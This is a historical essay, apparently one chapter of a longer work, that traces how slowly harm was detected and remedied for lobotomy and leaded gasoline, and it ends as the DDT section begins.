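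In the United States, the neurologist Walter Freeman and the neurosurgeon James Watts began operating on 14 September 1936. Youngson and Schott (1996) recount in *Adventures with an Ice Pick* that their first patient, a 63-year-old woman from Kansas, nearly refused when she learned that she would lose her curls. Freeman promised to save them but did not, and noted afterwards that "she no longer cared". A week later she could not recite the days of the week or write a sensible sentence. Her speech largely returned within days, and Freeman pronounced her cured. By 19 December, he and Watts had operated on 20 patients. Eight had a second operation, two of those eight had a third, and two of the 20 died.

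Freeman told a Washington reporter about the operations before he told his colleagues, and the newspapers were enthusiastic. One headline read "No Worse Than Removing Tooth". But each lobotomy needed a surgeon and an operating theatre, which most asylums lacked. In 1946 Freeman began using a method adapted from the Italian psychiatrist Amarro Fiamberti. He stunned the patient with electric shocks, hammered a pick through the thin bone above each eye and swung it to cut the fibres. This took a few minutes, and he thought doctors without surgical training could do it. Watts objected and ended their partnership in 1947. In West Virginia, 228 patients had the operation in twelve days as part of Freeman's project. Moniz, whom Freeman had nominated, shared the Nobel Prize for medicine in 1949.

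Surgeons had performed at least 500 of these operations worldwide by 1940, according to *Neurosurgery for mental disorder past and present* (1999). *Family influence and psychiatric care*, a history of mental hospitals in Devon, puts the total for England and Wales from 1942 to 1954 at more than 10,000. The other counts, from several authors, do not all agree.

| Country | Period | Operations | Reported by |
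|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales | To the end of 1944 | At least 1,000 | Robin |
| England and Wales | To about 1952 | About 8,000 | Robin |
| United States | 1949 alone | More than 5,000 | Torkildsen |
| United States | To 1951 | More than 18,000 | Robin, citing Freeman |
| United States | To 1955 | More than 40,000 | Youngson and Schott |
| United States | 1940s and early 1950s | About 50,000 | Astral Codex Ten |
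| Norway | 1940 to 1960 | About 3,000 | Torkildsen |

The American figures are hard to reconcile. For the total to rise from 18,000 in 1951 to 40,000 in 1955, surgeons would have had to keep up the 1949 rate for four more years, including the first year or so when a drug was available as an alternative. Either Freeman's count missed many operations or the later totals are too high. Norway, with little more than three million people, operated on a larger share of its population than the United States did, even if the highest American total is right.

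### Why visible harm did not count as failure

The operation's own promoters gave the first warning. In November 1936, after six operations, Freeman and Watts wrote that "every patient probably loses something by this operation, some spontaneity, some sparkle". They advised using it only on a small group of carefully selected patients. But they considered the loss acceptable in return for relief, so they did not treat further reports of it as evidence against the operation.

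Such reports soon appeared. In 1946 Ström-Olsen, who worked at Runwell, listed the changes he had seen after surgery, including selfishness, apathy, childishness, tactlessness and a weaker sense of responsibility. Rylander observed in 1947 that patients could seem quite normal in a clinical examination but react to events differently than before. When he asked them whether anything unpleasant had changed, they always said no. People injured by a drug usually complain, but these patients had lost some of the insight needed to recognise their injury. Those who did complain were mental patients, whom few people would believe. In Tennessee Williams's play *Suddenly, Last Summer* (1958), a woman who wants her niece lobotomised to keep a family secret counts on people not believing the niece.

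Doctors meanwhile recorded the changes that were easy to see. Patients who had screamed and fought now sat quietly, needed less restraint and perhaps went home, while their intelligence test scores seemed not to fall. These changes were real, and they mattered greatly to staff in overcrowded wards. But Robin pointed out that a patient could become more demented and yet, by being quieter, more acceptable to other people. In 1949 McLardy and Meyer reported that patients improved more when the surgeon had isolated more of the prefrontal cortex, and that personality change followed roughly the same pattern. The benefit and the damage may often have been the same effect. Freeman and Watts came close to treating them as one when they operated under local anaesthetic. They asked the patient to sing or do sums, and cut further if they saw no disorientation.

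In 1946 the Ontario surgeon Kenneth McKenzie and his colleague Proctor reported on 27 patients who had undergone lobotomy since 1941, and counted only four as total failures. TVO, the province's public broadcaster, describes a 23-year-old man who was not among those four, though he relapsed twice, wandered from home and could not keep a job for more than a few months.

Short follow-up also hid physical harm. A British survey of 1,000 patients, published in 1947, found epileptic fits after surgery in 3.3 percent. Stengel followed patients for longer and found fits in 11 percent of the 327 who had no earlier epilepsy. More than a third of those affected had their first fit at least two years after the operation. Among the patients with schizophrenia whom Robin studied most closely, 18 percent had fits. Most estimates of deaths from the operation lie between 1 and 4 percent. Torkildsen's figure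 of 14 percent for Freeman's patients is far out of line with these estimates and would mean nearly 500 deaths among Freeman's 3,439 operations.

Most of the favourable reports also came from the people who performed the operation or referred patients for it, and few included a comparison group, a common omission in psychiatry. Foulds counted the treatment trials in one psychiatric journal in 1957 and found that 75 of 76 trials without a control group claimed success, compared with 8 of 23 with one.

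### Studies with a comparison group

Many mental patients recovered without surgery. Stalker reviewed nearly 4,000 published cases of schizophrenia in 1939 and found that 26 percent had left hospital, and the outlook for depression was better. *Leucotomy in England and Wales, 1942-1954* (Tooth and Newton, 1961) surveyed the operation nationally. *Family influence and psychiatric care* gives the best-known British figure, that more than 40 percent of patients recovered or greatly improved. According to the Devon history, this figure is doubtful because the survey came too early to assess long-term effects. The lack of a comparison with patients who did not have surgery is a more serious problem, because nobody can tell how many would have improved anyway.

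The Columbia-Greystone project, which published its first results in 1949, had a comparison group. Researchers selected 48 patients from a hospital of 5,700, sorted them into pairs and operated on one member of each. All the patients received equally intensive rehabilitation, and doctors drew blood from the unoperated ones to imitate the blood loss of surgery. After seven months, 11 operated patients and 4 of the others had left hospital. However, the choice of patients favoured surgery. Ten were physically unfit and went into the comparison group, and in the remaining pairs the researchers operated on the patient with the better outlook. A follow-up after two to four years, which included patients from a second hospital, found 18 of 97 operated patients and 5 of 44 others out of hospital, and concluded that the groups "did not differ in outcome". With so few patients, it could have missed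 a modest benefit.

Freeman preferred to cite West Virginia, where 85 of 228 operated patients were out of hospital after a year, compared with 5 of 202 whose relatives had refused the operation. Robin found in the full report that only the operated patients had attended lectures on how to recover and mass meetings with families. The hospitals had also sent them home within two weeks where possible and urged relatives to persevere through bad spells. Of the 135 sent home, 50 had relapsed within the year. Powell found that, of 71 West Virginia patients studied five years after surgery, 22 had been able to leave hospital, compared with 37 of 71 unoperated patients. Powell's comparison is no fairer than Freeman's, because the unoperated patients had been ill for less time.

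Robin's own study, *A Controlled Study of the Effects of Leucotomy* (1958), was larger and more careful, and reported the main results from Runwell. He took all 198 patients there who had undergone the operation and had entered the hospital by the end of 1950. He paired each with a patient of the same sex who was about the same age on admission, had been admitted at about the same time and was still in the hospital on the day of the operation. When he found no exact match, he tried to choose someone with a worse outlook, which if anything favoured surgery. By the end of 1955, 84 operated patients and 80 unoperated patients had left Runwell. As far as national records showed, 42 operated and 38 unoperated patients had gone home and not returned to any mental hospital. Operated patients with schizophrenia left more often at first, but more of them came back.

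Surgery did not improve behaviour on the wards either. In 1957 Robin had nurses rate the remaining patients with schizophrenia, letting the nurses believe the ratings were for another project. The two groups had similar ratings on nearly every item.

If doctors had picked the most disturbed patients for surgery, an equal outcome would hide a benefit. Robin checked the case notes for the first three months after admission and found the groups similar, except that the operated patients had more often expressed delusions. He did not compare behaviour just before surgery, but suggested that a psychiatrist might have been influenced by a violent spell that was not typical of the patient. That is plausible, but only random allocation could have settled the question.

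McKenzie and Kaczanowski (1964), in *Prefrontal Leukotomy*, compared 183 operated patients in Ontario with a closely similar group and found no significant difference in discharge after five years. Their study could have the same selection bias. But McKenzie had good reason to hope for a different result, having earlier reported only four failures among his first 27 patients, and Todkill (1999) describes the later finding as unexpected.

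### Patients with no other treatment

Some patients were grateful. One of Watts's patients wrote a poem in about 1942 thanking him for saving the patient's mind, and in the 1960s Freeman emptied shoeboxes of patients' Christmas cards in front of sceptical colleagues. Swayze (1995) notes in *Frontal Leukotomy and Related Psychosurgical Procedures in the Era Before Antipsychotics (1935-1954)* that the early uncontrolled studies reported considerable benefit in at least a third of patients. One controlled study gives this claim some support. Medina and colleagues compared 25 pairs of patients in 1954, about twelve years after surgery, and rated 44 percent of the operated patients as markedly improved, against 4 percent of the others. However, only one of the 50 had gone home, and the operated patients had become markedly worse at grasping a situation as a whole. For someone who had spent years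 in terror, the relief may still have been worth that loss, and discharge counts would not show it.

Some of these patients did have no alternative. In England and Wales in 1949, a patient who had been in hospital for two years had about a 1 in 14 chance of discharge, and one who had been there for 25 years had about a 1 in 200 chance. But 80 of Robin's 198 unoperated patients left hospital, so for many people the alternative was to wait. Doctors also operated on people who had not exhausted other treatments. In 1938 Watts and Freeman proposed operating only after every recognised treatment had failed, but by 1957 Freeman was advising surgery within the first year of illness if progress was poor. In 1960 he operated on Howard Dully, a twelve-year-old, essentially because the boy's stepmother disliked him, according to Astral Codex Ten.

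### Why doctors stopped

Valenstein argues that lobotomy fell out of use because chlorpromazine, the first effective antipsychotic, replaced it. The FDA approved the drug in 1954. It calmed many of the patients surgeons had been operating on, it was cheap and simple to give, and doctors could stop it if they saw it doing harm.

The timing is consistent with the drug contributing to the operation's decline. Surgeons in England and Wales performed roughly 900 operations a year between 1945 and 1952 and roughly 1,000 a year in 1953 and 1954, so the practice had not collapsed before the drug arrived. By 1959 the journal of the Norwegian Medical Association was describing leucotomy as a closed chapter.

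The evidence arrived too late to have started the decline. Robin published in 1958, and McKenzie and Kaczanowski published ten years after chlorpromazine's approval. The Columbia-Greystone results were available earlier but had not stopped lobotomies in West Virginia. A columnist in The Spectator (1959) who cited Robin's study still thought the operation's small place was secure "until something better comes along". Accumulating evidence probably did more to prevent a revival than to cause the decline.

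Lobotomy had critics from the beginning. When Freeman presented his first cases, Lewis Polack told him that "it is not an operation, but a mutilation". Many psychiatrists agreed but kept their objections within the profession. These objections had limited effect while hospitals had little else to offer, but critics could prevail once superintendents had another way to calm a ward. Torkildsen thinks that fiction also helped turn the public against lobotomy. That is likely, but the most famous example, Ken Kesey's *One Flew Over the Cuckoo's Nest*, appeared in 1962, when the operation was already in decline.

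Views of consent changed later still. In the 1940s and 1950s, relatives usually decided whether a patient would have the operation, so many comparison groups consisted of patients whose families had refused. Public concern about surgery on people who could not freely consent grew during the 1960s and 1970s and led to hearings in the U.S. Congress. By then few surgeons were still performing lobotomies, so this concern explains the limits on later brain surgery better than the decline of lobotomy.

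The Soviet Union prohibited lobotomy without waiting for a drug to replace it. Torkildsen dates the ban to 1950 and gives inhumanity as the reason. Robin quotes the order from a medical yearbook, which dates it to 1951. In it, Soviet officials gave medical reasons, writing that controlled checks had found no advantage over other methods and that the operation caused irreversible brain changes that made further treatment impossible. Robin could find no details of those checks, so their quality is unknown, but the conclusion matches his own, which he reached seven or eight years later. A central authority could end the practice by order, whereas elsewhere thousands of doctors and families made separate decisions.

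### Brain surgery after lobotomy

The American government came closest to an official verdict on psychosurgery, or brain surgery for mental disorder, in 1977, when the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects endorsed its continued, limited use. By then surgeons had turned to smaller, more precise operations.

A few hospitals still perform psychiatric brain surgery, mainly for obsessive-compulsive disorder and depression that have resisted other treatment. *The Evolution of Modern Ablative Surgery* describes limbic leucotomy, in which the surgeon passes an electrode through small holes in the skull and heats its tip to 85°C for a minute at each chosen point. In one series of 66 patients, 89 percent of those with obsessive-compulsive disorder and 78 percent of those with depression improved. Those rates are well above Moniz's, but like his, they come from patients who all had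 the operation, with no comparison group. *Magnetic Resonance-Guided Focused Ultrasound Surgery for Obsessive-Compulsive Disorders* discusses a newer technique that uses focused sound waves to destroy a small target in the brain without opening the skull.

### The three intervals

Doctors could see the harm of lobotomy within days, but to reject the operation they also had to learn that it did little good, which took much longer. Detection can therefore be dated either to 1947, by which time Ström-Olsen and Rylander had described the damage to personality, or to 1958, when Robin's study provided the first strong evidence that operated patients left hospital no more often than others. That evidence became stronger in 1964.

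| Interval | If detection means the damage to personality (1947) | If it also means the lack of benefit (1958 to 1964) |
|---|---|---|
| Detection lag, from routine use (1936 to 1942) | 5 to 11 years | 16 to 28 years |
| Reversal lag, to the Soviet ban (1950) | 3 years | Minus 8 to minus 14 years |
| Tail, from the Soviet ban | At least 17 years | At least 17 years |

The date of adoption is uncertain too. Freeman and Watts began operating in 1936, but surgeons had performed only about 500 lobotomies worldwide by 1940, and routine use in Britain began in about 1942. The operation continued until at least 1967, when Freeman performed his last lobotomy, and a few other surgeons may have kept performing it into the 1970s.

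The short lag between lobotomy's adoption and the Soviet ban does not reflect the situation of most patients, because the ban did not apply in the countries where Freeman had the most influence. American hospitals gave up the operation one by one after 1954, so the American reversal has no single date.

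## Leaded gasoline: on sale from 1923 until 2021

Leaded gasoline first went on sale in the United States on 1 February 1923, and the last filling stations to sell it, in Algeria, had stopped by July 2021. The additive was tetraethyl lead, a liquid compound that kept engines from knocking and released lead in the exhaust. Its effects on people were harder to study than those of lobotomy. Psychiatrists could have compared lobotomised patients with others at any time, though few did, but by the time researchers studied leaded gasoline, almost everyone had been exposed.

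### Engine knock and its remedies

In a gasoline engine, a piston compresses a mixture of fuel and air, and a spark ignites it. Compressing the mixture more gets more power from the same fuel, but too much compression makes part of the mixture explode on its own instead of burning smoothly outward from the spark. The driver hears this as a knock, and the engine loses power and may be damaged. A fuel's octane rating measures its resistance to knocking.

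On 9 December 1921, Thomas Midgley's team at General Motors in Dayton, Ohio, found that adding two to four grams of tetraethyl lead to a gallon of gasoline stopped engine knock, at a cost of about a penny. *Ethyl* (Kovarik, 2005) shows that the team already knew of other remedies. Ethanol, the alcohol in drinks, worked just as well at 10 to 20 percent of the fuel, and about two dozen industrial countries used it this way. In internal memos, Midgley called alcohol the fuel of the future. General Motors expected oil to run short in about 25 years and hoped that by then drivers would have high-compression engines that could switch to alcohol.

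Lead looked more profitable than alcohol, which anyone could distil, because General Motors and its partners controlled the patents on lead in fuel. In March 1923 Midgley calculated that the company could capture 20 percent of the gasoline market and make 3 cents a gallon, or about $36 million a year.

Alcohol also had a supply problem. Midgley's figures imply a national market of about 6 billion gallons a year, so a 10 percent blend for every motorist would have required 600 million gallons of alcohol. But refiners were already selling other anti-knock fuels, including blends with benzene. When Midgley told chemists in 1925 that tetraethyl lead was the only material available, he contradicted his own published work. It is less certain whether the alternatives could have served the whole country as cheaply.

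### Warnings before the first sale, and deaths after it

In October 1922, four months before the fuel went on sale, the chemist William Mansfield Clark warned the US Public Health Service of "a serious menace to the public health". He thought lead dust would hang low over busy streets. An assistant surgeon general wanted experiments, but the director of the division responsible objected that they might take a year and that ordinary use would show whether the fuel was dangerous. *A 'Gift of God'?* (Rosner and Markowitz, 1985) traces this exchange through the service's letters. The Surgeon General asked the chemical company DuPont, a partner of General Motors, about the risk. Midgley replied that the companies had considered it very seriously but had no experimental data.

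General Motors then paid the federal Bureau of Mines to expose animals to the exhaust. The first contract, in September 1923, left the bureau fairly free to publish its conclusions. By June 1924 the company had the right to comment on manuscripts before publication. Two months later the Ethyl Corporation, which General Motors and its partners had just set up to sell the additive, asked for the right to approve the manuscripts, and the bureau agreed.

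The workers who made the concentrated additive were the first to suffer. In late October 1924, men at Standard Oil's Bayway refinery in New Jersey began to hallucinate and turn violent. Of 49 workers in the tetraethyl lead plant, five died within days and 35 fell seriously ill. Others had already died at a General Motors site in Dayton and at DuPont's plant in Deepwater, New Jersey, which workers called the House of the Butterflies because so many of them saw imaginary insects. A speaker at a conference the next year put the total at 11 deaths, but Kovarik's figures for the three sites add up to at least 19.

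Midgley washed his hands in tetraethyl lead in front of reporters to show that it was safe. About a year earlier, he had taken a long holiday in Florida to recover from lead poisoning. On 31 October, the day after the fifth death at Bayway, the Bureau of Mines announced that the danger of lead building up in the streets was "seemingly remote". Alice Hamilton of Harvard, a leading authority on industrial poisons, pointed out that the bureau had kept the cages in its animal tests well ventilated and had not let lead dust collect. New York City, Philadelphia and other places banned the fuel despite the bureau's announcement.

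The deaths proved that the concentrated additive could kill, but left open whether its much more dilute residue in exhaust was harmful. The companies could promise to make their factories safer without giving up the product.

### The conference of 1925 and the seven-month study

The Ethyl Corporation suspended sales in May 1925. Nriagu (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"*, dates the suspension to 5 May and calls it a masterful public relations exercise ahead of the Surgeon General's conference on 20 May. Rosner and Markowitz place the suspension at the end of the conference, which makes it look more like a concession.

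More than 100 people from industry, labour and public health met in Washington for one day. Frank Howard, speaking for Ethyl, called the additive an "apparent gift of God" that would save petroleum. Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist who had predicted that conditions would slowly worsen, wanted the companies to prove the additive harmless before selling it. Hamilton said that managers could control conditions in a factory but that nobody could control them across the whole country.

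Most public health officials at the meeting disagreed with Henderson and Hamilton and thought it unfair to ban the fuel without evidence of injury. Emery Hayhurst, of the Ohio health department, argued that 27 months of sales should already have produced some poisonings. Few people knew that he was also a consultant to Ethyl. The meeting could not have banned the fuel anyway. The Surgeon General reminded everyone that no federal law let his service stop shipments of such a substance, even if it proved harmful.

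He appointed a committee of medical scientists, which had about seven months. Its investigators examined 252 men in Dayton and Cincinnati:

| Group | Men |
|---|---|
| Drivers using leaded gasoline | 77 |
| Drivers using unleaded gasoline | 36 |
| Garage and filling-station workers handling leaded gasoline | 57 |
| Garage and filling-station workers handling unleaded gasoline | 21 |
| Workers in two factories with heavy lead dust | 61 |

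They found some damaged red blood cells but no obvious signs of lead poisoning. The drivers had used leaded fuel for two years at most, and the study included no children. To judge the danger to the wider public, the committee relied on an Ethyl laboratory test. The test implied that 70 percent of the lead stayed in the engine and half of the rest went into the oil, leaving 15 percent to enter the air. Independent scientists who measured street air in the 1960s found far more lead than the committee had expected.

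In January 1926 the committee reported "no good grounds" for prohibiting the fuel, provided that regulations governed its sale and use. It also warned that longer exposure might cause chronic disease and urged Congress to pay for further studies. The government never funded them, and sales resumed that June.

The committee had recognised the weakness of its study. It had 57 drivers and garage workers who used only unleaded fuel, and following them and the exposed men for twenty years might have revealed an effect. But the comparison would have weakened with time, because roughly 90 percent of American gasoline contained lead from about 1930 until 1976.

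### Kehoe and "normal" lead

Robert Kehoe, a young physician at the University of Cincinnati, began investigating the Dayton plant for General Motors in 1924. At the conference, he told critics that the company would stop distributing the fuel at once if anyone could show an actual danger to the public, but that until then nobody should discard such a useful product on the basis of opinion. This put the burden of proof on the critics while the public continued to breathe the exhaust.

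Over the next forty years Kehoe developed a theory to go with the rule. He held that people naturally absorb lead, that the body excretes about as much as it takes in, and that lead does no harm below about 80 micrograms per decilitre of blood. He thought the public's exposure was far below that threshold, and in 1966 he told the Senate that even infants had not developed lead poisoning below it.

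The theory depended on finding lead in people with no special exposure. Kehoe first tested workers at the Dayton plant who did not handle tetraethyl lead. When critics objected that the factory had contaminated these workers too, he went to a village outside Mexico City and found lead in the villagers as well. But Needleman (1998) points out in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe* that the villagers cooked in and ate from pottery that contained lead, so they had been exposed too.

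Kehoe also had volunteers eat or breathe measured amounts of lead for months or years while he recorded how much they excreted. These experiments could detect illness that a doctor would notice in an adult, but not a small loss in a child's ability to learn.

Few other scientists were in a position to check him. He wrote that his laboratory was the only source of new information on safe levels of lead. The lead industry built and equipped that laboratory and paid his salary, apart from one dollar a year from the university. He was also Ethyl's medical director.

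By 1934, nine countries and the Australian state of Queensland had restricted or banned lead paint because of published medical reports, according to *Round and Round It Goes*, a history of childhood lead poisoning. In the United States, Randolph Byers found behaviour problems in 20 children who had had lead poisoning. In 1943 lead industry officials offered him research money and threatened to sue him when he refused it, and his research did not continue.

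By the early 1950s the makers of tetraethyl lead were using more than 100,000 tons of lead a year.

### Patterson's search for uncontaminated samples

Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, began studying lead pollution by accident. He was calculating the age of the Earth from the lead that uranium produces as it decays, and stray lead kept contaminating his samples. He found it in the air, the water, his chemicals and his own hair. To keep it out, he filtered the air, purified the chemicals and had everyone in the laboratory wear gowns and masks. He then realised that other scientists, who had not taken these precautions, had been measuring their own contamination and mistaking it for the natural level of lead.

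In September 1965 Patterson published his estimate that Americans carried up to 100 times as much lead as their preindustrial ancestors and were suffering "severe chronic lead insult", as Caltech recounts. He put the natural level in air at 0.0005 micrograms per cubic metre. City air contained more than 1 microgram, over 2,000 times as much. Patterson described the lead levels that Kehoe called normal as only "typical".

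If he was right, hardly anyone alive could serve as an unexposed comparison, so Patterson measured lead in mummies from before the Iron Age, tuna from deep in the Pacific and cores of Greenland ice, whose layers he could date. These samples showed how little lead was natural, but not how the excess affected health. Patterson inferred harm from the size of the increase and the principle that poisoning comes in degrees, with no sharp line between safe and sick.

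Kehoe, who reviewed the paper for the journal, called Patterson "woefully ignorant" and recommended publication so that others could demolish the argument. Representatives of Ethyl visited Patterson and, by his account, tried to buy him with research money. Afterwards the Public Health Service and the American Petroleum Institute did not renew his contracts, and some of the university's trustees tried to have him dismissed. Needleman's account of these events relies partly on a letter Patterson wrote to him in 1992.

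In June 1966 Kehoe and Patterson testified before a Senate subcommittee chaired by Edmund Muskie. Kehoe said that lead in Cincinnati's air had fallen despite heavier traffic. Needleman notes that more of the early samples had come from industrial sites, which may explain the decline. Patterson cited blood measurements of 0.17 parts per million in city residents and 0.11 in people outside the cities. Nobody was free of lead, but some people had much more than others, so researchers could still compare them.

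Patterson's paper did not settle the matter, as other experts took longer to persuade. In 1970 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) paid for a study by the National Research Council, which left out Patterson and made Kehoe a consultant. A DuPont scientist who had long called tetraethyl lead harmless wrote two of the main sections. The 1972 report found no conclusive evidence that air containing less than 2 micrograms of lead per cubic metre raised the level of lead in blood. The choice of contributors makes this finding weak evidence about lead.

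### Needleman's milk teeth

Herbert Needleman, a paediatrician with training in psychiatry, met a teenager at a Philadelphia health centre who had trouble with words and ideas, and wondered how many such children had undetected lead poisoning. Blood tests show only recent exposure. Bone stores lead for years, but taking a sample is painful, so Needleman turned to milk teeth, which also store lead and which children shed. According to The Pump Handle, a public health blog, his first test used 109 milk teeth from Philadelphia and showed the roughly fivefold gap in lead levels between city and suburban children.

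That study, published in 1972, measured only exposure. Between 1975 and 1978, Needleman and his colleagues recruited first and second graders in Chelsea and Somerville, Massachusetts, for the main study. They analysed teeth from 2,146 children and asked the teachers who collected the teeth to rate each child's behaviour in class. They compared 58 children with the most lead, at least 27 parts per million, with 100 who had the least, under 5.1.

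*Deficits in psychologic and classroom performance of children* presented the results in March 1979. The high-lead children scored significantly lower on a standard intelligence test, especially its verbal parts, and on tests of attention and of processing speech. The researchers checked 39 other characteristics, and none explained the differences. In the teachers' ratings of all 2,146 children, problem behaviour became more common as tooth lead rose. The exposures were too low to cause symptoms a doctor would diagnose as lead poisoning.

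A comparison like this can't rule out every other difference between the families. But behaviour problems rose steadily with lead, which makes coincidence less likely, and researchers in other countries obtained similar results. Because the low-lead group had also grown up with leaded gasoline, the study measured the effect of more lead rather than less, and could have missed damage common to both groups.

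According to Kovarik, a scientist working with the lead industry accused Needleman in 1982 of manipulating his data. An EPA science advisory council eventually dismissed the charge, and the agency accepted the work as a pioneering study. In 1991 Needleman faced another misconduct inquiry, this time through the National Institutes of Health, which a law firm representing Ethyl had suggested. That inquiry also cleared his methods and conclusions.

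Later research found harm below Kehoe's threshold. In *What can the study of lead teach us about other toxicants?* (1990), Needleman reported effects on intelligence, language and attention in children with as little as 15 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood, the average for American children in 1978.

Needleman's measurements of lead in children's teeth could not show how much came from gasoline, since children also swallowed old paint. A national health survey that took blood samples between 1976 and 1980 provided better evidence. Over those years, Americans' average blood lead fell by more than a third while the amount of lead in gasoline fell by about half, and the two declined almost in parallel. Food companies were also using less lead solder in cans, so gasoline may not account for all of the decline in blood lead. But as with thalidomide, reducing the exposure created a comparison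 that had been missing while everyone was exposed. By the late 1990s, children's average blood lead had fallen to 3.6 micrograms.

### Catalytic converters and the American phase-down

The United States had begun removing lead from gasoline before Needleman published, largely to reduce smog. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required a 90 percent cut in carbon monoxide, nitrogen oxides and unburned fuel from cars. General Motors favoured the catalytic converter, a device in the exhaust system that breaks down these gases on a platinum surface. Lead coats the platinum and ruins it, so General Motors now needed unleaded fuel. The company had introduced leaded gasoline but had sold its share of Ethyl in 1962.

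In 1973 the EPA also ordered refiners to reduce the lead in all their gasoline. The average was then 2.2 grams a gallon, and the limit was to fall from 1.7 grams in 1975 to 0.5 in 1979. Ethyl sued, and in late 1974 a panel of appeal judges threw out the rule as "arbitrary and capricious". The full court reinstated it in 1976, holding that the Clean Air Act was precautionary and did not require the proof of actual harm that Kehoe had demanded of critics half a century earlier.

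Pumps for unleaded fuel and new cars with converters appeared from 1975. Converters alone would have ended leaded gasoline slowly, because drivers of older cars could keep buying it. In 1985, 40 percent of the gasoline sold was still leaded. The health evidence mattered more at this stage than the converters did. The EPA cut the limit for leaded gasoline from 1.1 grams a gallon to 0.5 in July 1985 and to 0.1 in January 1986. Leaded fuel stayed on sale for road vehicles until 1 January 1996, when it made up less than 1 percent of the market, although some writers date the American ban to 1986.

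### The rest of the world

In 1986, Japan became the first country to ban leaded gasoline completely, according to Our World in Data's *How the world eliminated lead from gasoline*. The European Union banned most of it in 2000. Poorer countries generally acted later, although the World Bank estimated in 1996 that health care savings would be more than ten times the cost of switching.

In 2002, the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) helped found a partnership of governments, campaigners and oil companies to end the use of leaded petrol. Drivers in 117 countries were still buying it, including, by UNEP's account, those in every African country. The obstacles were often practical. Some refineries needed lead to make fuel with enough octane, many air-quality rules dated from colonial times, and people believed that unleaded fuel would damage their engines. The partnership published a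 study to counter that belief, helped refineries convert and paid for blood tests in Ghana and Kenya, which found dangerous levels of lead in children. It also urged governments to import unleaded fuel if local refiners would not produce it. By 2006, all of sub-Saharan Africa had stopped using leaded petrol.

The remaining countries, mostly in North Africa, the Middle East and Asia, took another 15 years. Innospec, the last maker of tetraethyl lead, stood to gain from delay, and in 2010 it pleaded guilty to bribing officials in Indonesia and Iraq to keep its sales. By 2020 only Algeria still sold leaded petrol to drivers. Its state oil company stopped making the fuel, and workers cleaned the tanks and distribution network over about ten months. In July 2021 the government confirmed that no filling station was selling it.

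Small aircraft with piston engines still burn leaded fuel, because some of those engines need higher octane than ordinary unleaded fuel provides. In October 2023 the EPA concluded that lead from these engines endangers public health. But in 2024 Congress required airports that had been selling leaded aviation fuel to keep it available until the end of 2030, or until they could offer an approved unleaded fuel suitable for nearly all piston aircraft. American pilots can still legally buy leaded fuel in late 2026.

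### Estimates of the total harm

A 1985 EPA study cited by Type Investigations (2000) estimated that lead-related heart disease had killed as many as 5,000 Americans a year before the phase-out. Doctors cannot identify these victims individually, so researchers have to estimate how much lead raises blood pressure and then how many additional deaths that increase causes. An error at either step changes the result.

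UNEP promotes a far larger figure, from a study at California State University that credits the end of leaded petrol with saving 1.2 million lives a year worldwide, including those of 125,000 children. Americans were about a twentieth of the world's population in 1985, so applying the EPA's rate worldwide would give roughly 100,000 lives saved a year. The larger estimate also counts kidney and neurological disease, and the world's population has grown since 1985, but the twelvefold gap mostly shows how much the estimates depend on their assumptions. Few countries measured blood lead before their phase-outs, so much of any worldwide total is extrapolation.

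The same study puts the economic benefit at $2.4 trillion a year and the number of crimes prevented at 58 million. The crime figure is the most doubtful, because it depends on the assumption that childhood lead exposure causes violence in adulthood. Needleman later found more lead in the bones of delinquent adolescents, which is consistent with this assumption, but poverty can expose a child to both lead and crime. The evidence for effects on blood lead and children's test scores is much stronger.

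Americans burned more than 6 million tons of lead in gasoline between 1926 and 1985. Some of it remains in city soil, where children still come into contact with it.

### The three intervals

| Interval | From | To | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection lag | First sales, February 1923 | Needleman's study, March 1979 | 56 years |
| Reversal lag | Needleman's study, March 1979 | Japan's complete ban, 1986 | About 7 years |
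| Tail, for road vehicles | Japan's complete ban, 1986 | End of sales in Algeria, July 2021 | About 35 years |

Dating detection to Patterson's 1965 paper would shorten the detection lag to 42 years and lengthen the reversal lag to about 21. Needleman's later study fits better because it measured the harm in children, while Patterson showed contamination and inferred the harm. Our World in Data dates the first clinical evidence to 1969, but the study it cites concerns acute poisoning by tetraethyl lead, which doctors had already seen in the Bayway workers in 1924.

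The delay between exposure and harm explains little of the 56 years, since the children in Needleman's study were only in first and second grade. The response also began earlier than the reversal lag suggests, because American refiners had been cutting lead under a binding rule since the 1970s.

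## DDT: withdrawn from farming, kept for malaria control

American companies began selling DDT to farmers and householders in 1945, and the US government ended nearly all of those sales on 31 December 1972. It still let manufacturers export DDT for malaria control, and health workers in southern Africa were still spraying it inside houses half a century later. DDT was used against both crop pests and disease-carrying insects, and it was much easier to replace in farming than in disease control. Leaded gasoline had only one main use, which governments could end once they had another way to raise octane.

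### How DDT kills and where it goes

Chemists first made DDT in the 1870s with no purpose in mind. In 1939 Paul Müller, at the Swiss company Geigy, found that it killed insects. A nerve cell fires when channels in its membrane open and let in sodium, and it recovers when they close. DDT holds the channels open, so the nerves fire repeatedly until the insect goes into spasms and dies. An insect absorbs DDT through its outer covering when it walks across a treated surface, so it doesn't have to eat any.

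DDT breaks down slowly and can remain in soil for years or decades. Much of it turns into a related compound, DDE, which lasts even longer. Both dissolve easily in fat but hardly at all in water, so animals store much of what they swallow in their body fat. Predators take in the DDT and DDE stored in their prey, so the concentration rises at each step of the food chain.

Between 1949 and 1957, the authorities treated Clear Lake in California three times with DDD, a close relative of DDT, to kill gnats. The water contained about 0.02 parts per million and the plankton about 5. Grebes, which eat fish, died there with up to 1,600 parts per million in their fat. These figures somewhat overstate the increase from water to bird, since the concentration in a whole grebe would be lower than in its fat, but testing the water alone would not have shown how contaminated the birds were.

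### Typhus, the Nobel Prize and the first warnings

An outbreak of typhus, which is spread by lice, began in Naples in October 1943. Bouwman, Bornman and colleagues report in *DDT*, a chapter in the European Environment Agency's 2013 volume, that health workers treated 1.3 million people with DDT over three weeks and that the epidemic was under control by January 1944. South Africa began spraying houses against malaria mosquitoes in 1946. Müller received the Nobel Prize for medicine in 1948. The speaker who presented the prize treated DDT's persistence as an advantage and took the growing resistance of flies as a reason to develop more insecticides.

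Farmers liked DDT because it was cheap, worked on many pests and did not need to be reapplied often. According to EPA's *DDT Regulatory History* (1975), Americans used about 1.35 billion pounds of it in the thirty years before the ban, and use peaked at about 80 million pounds in 1959.

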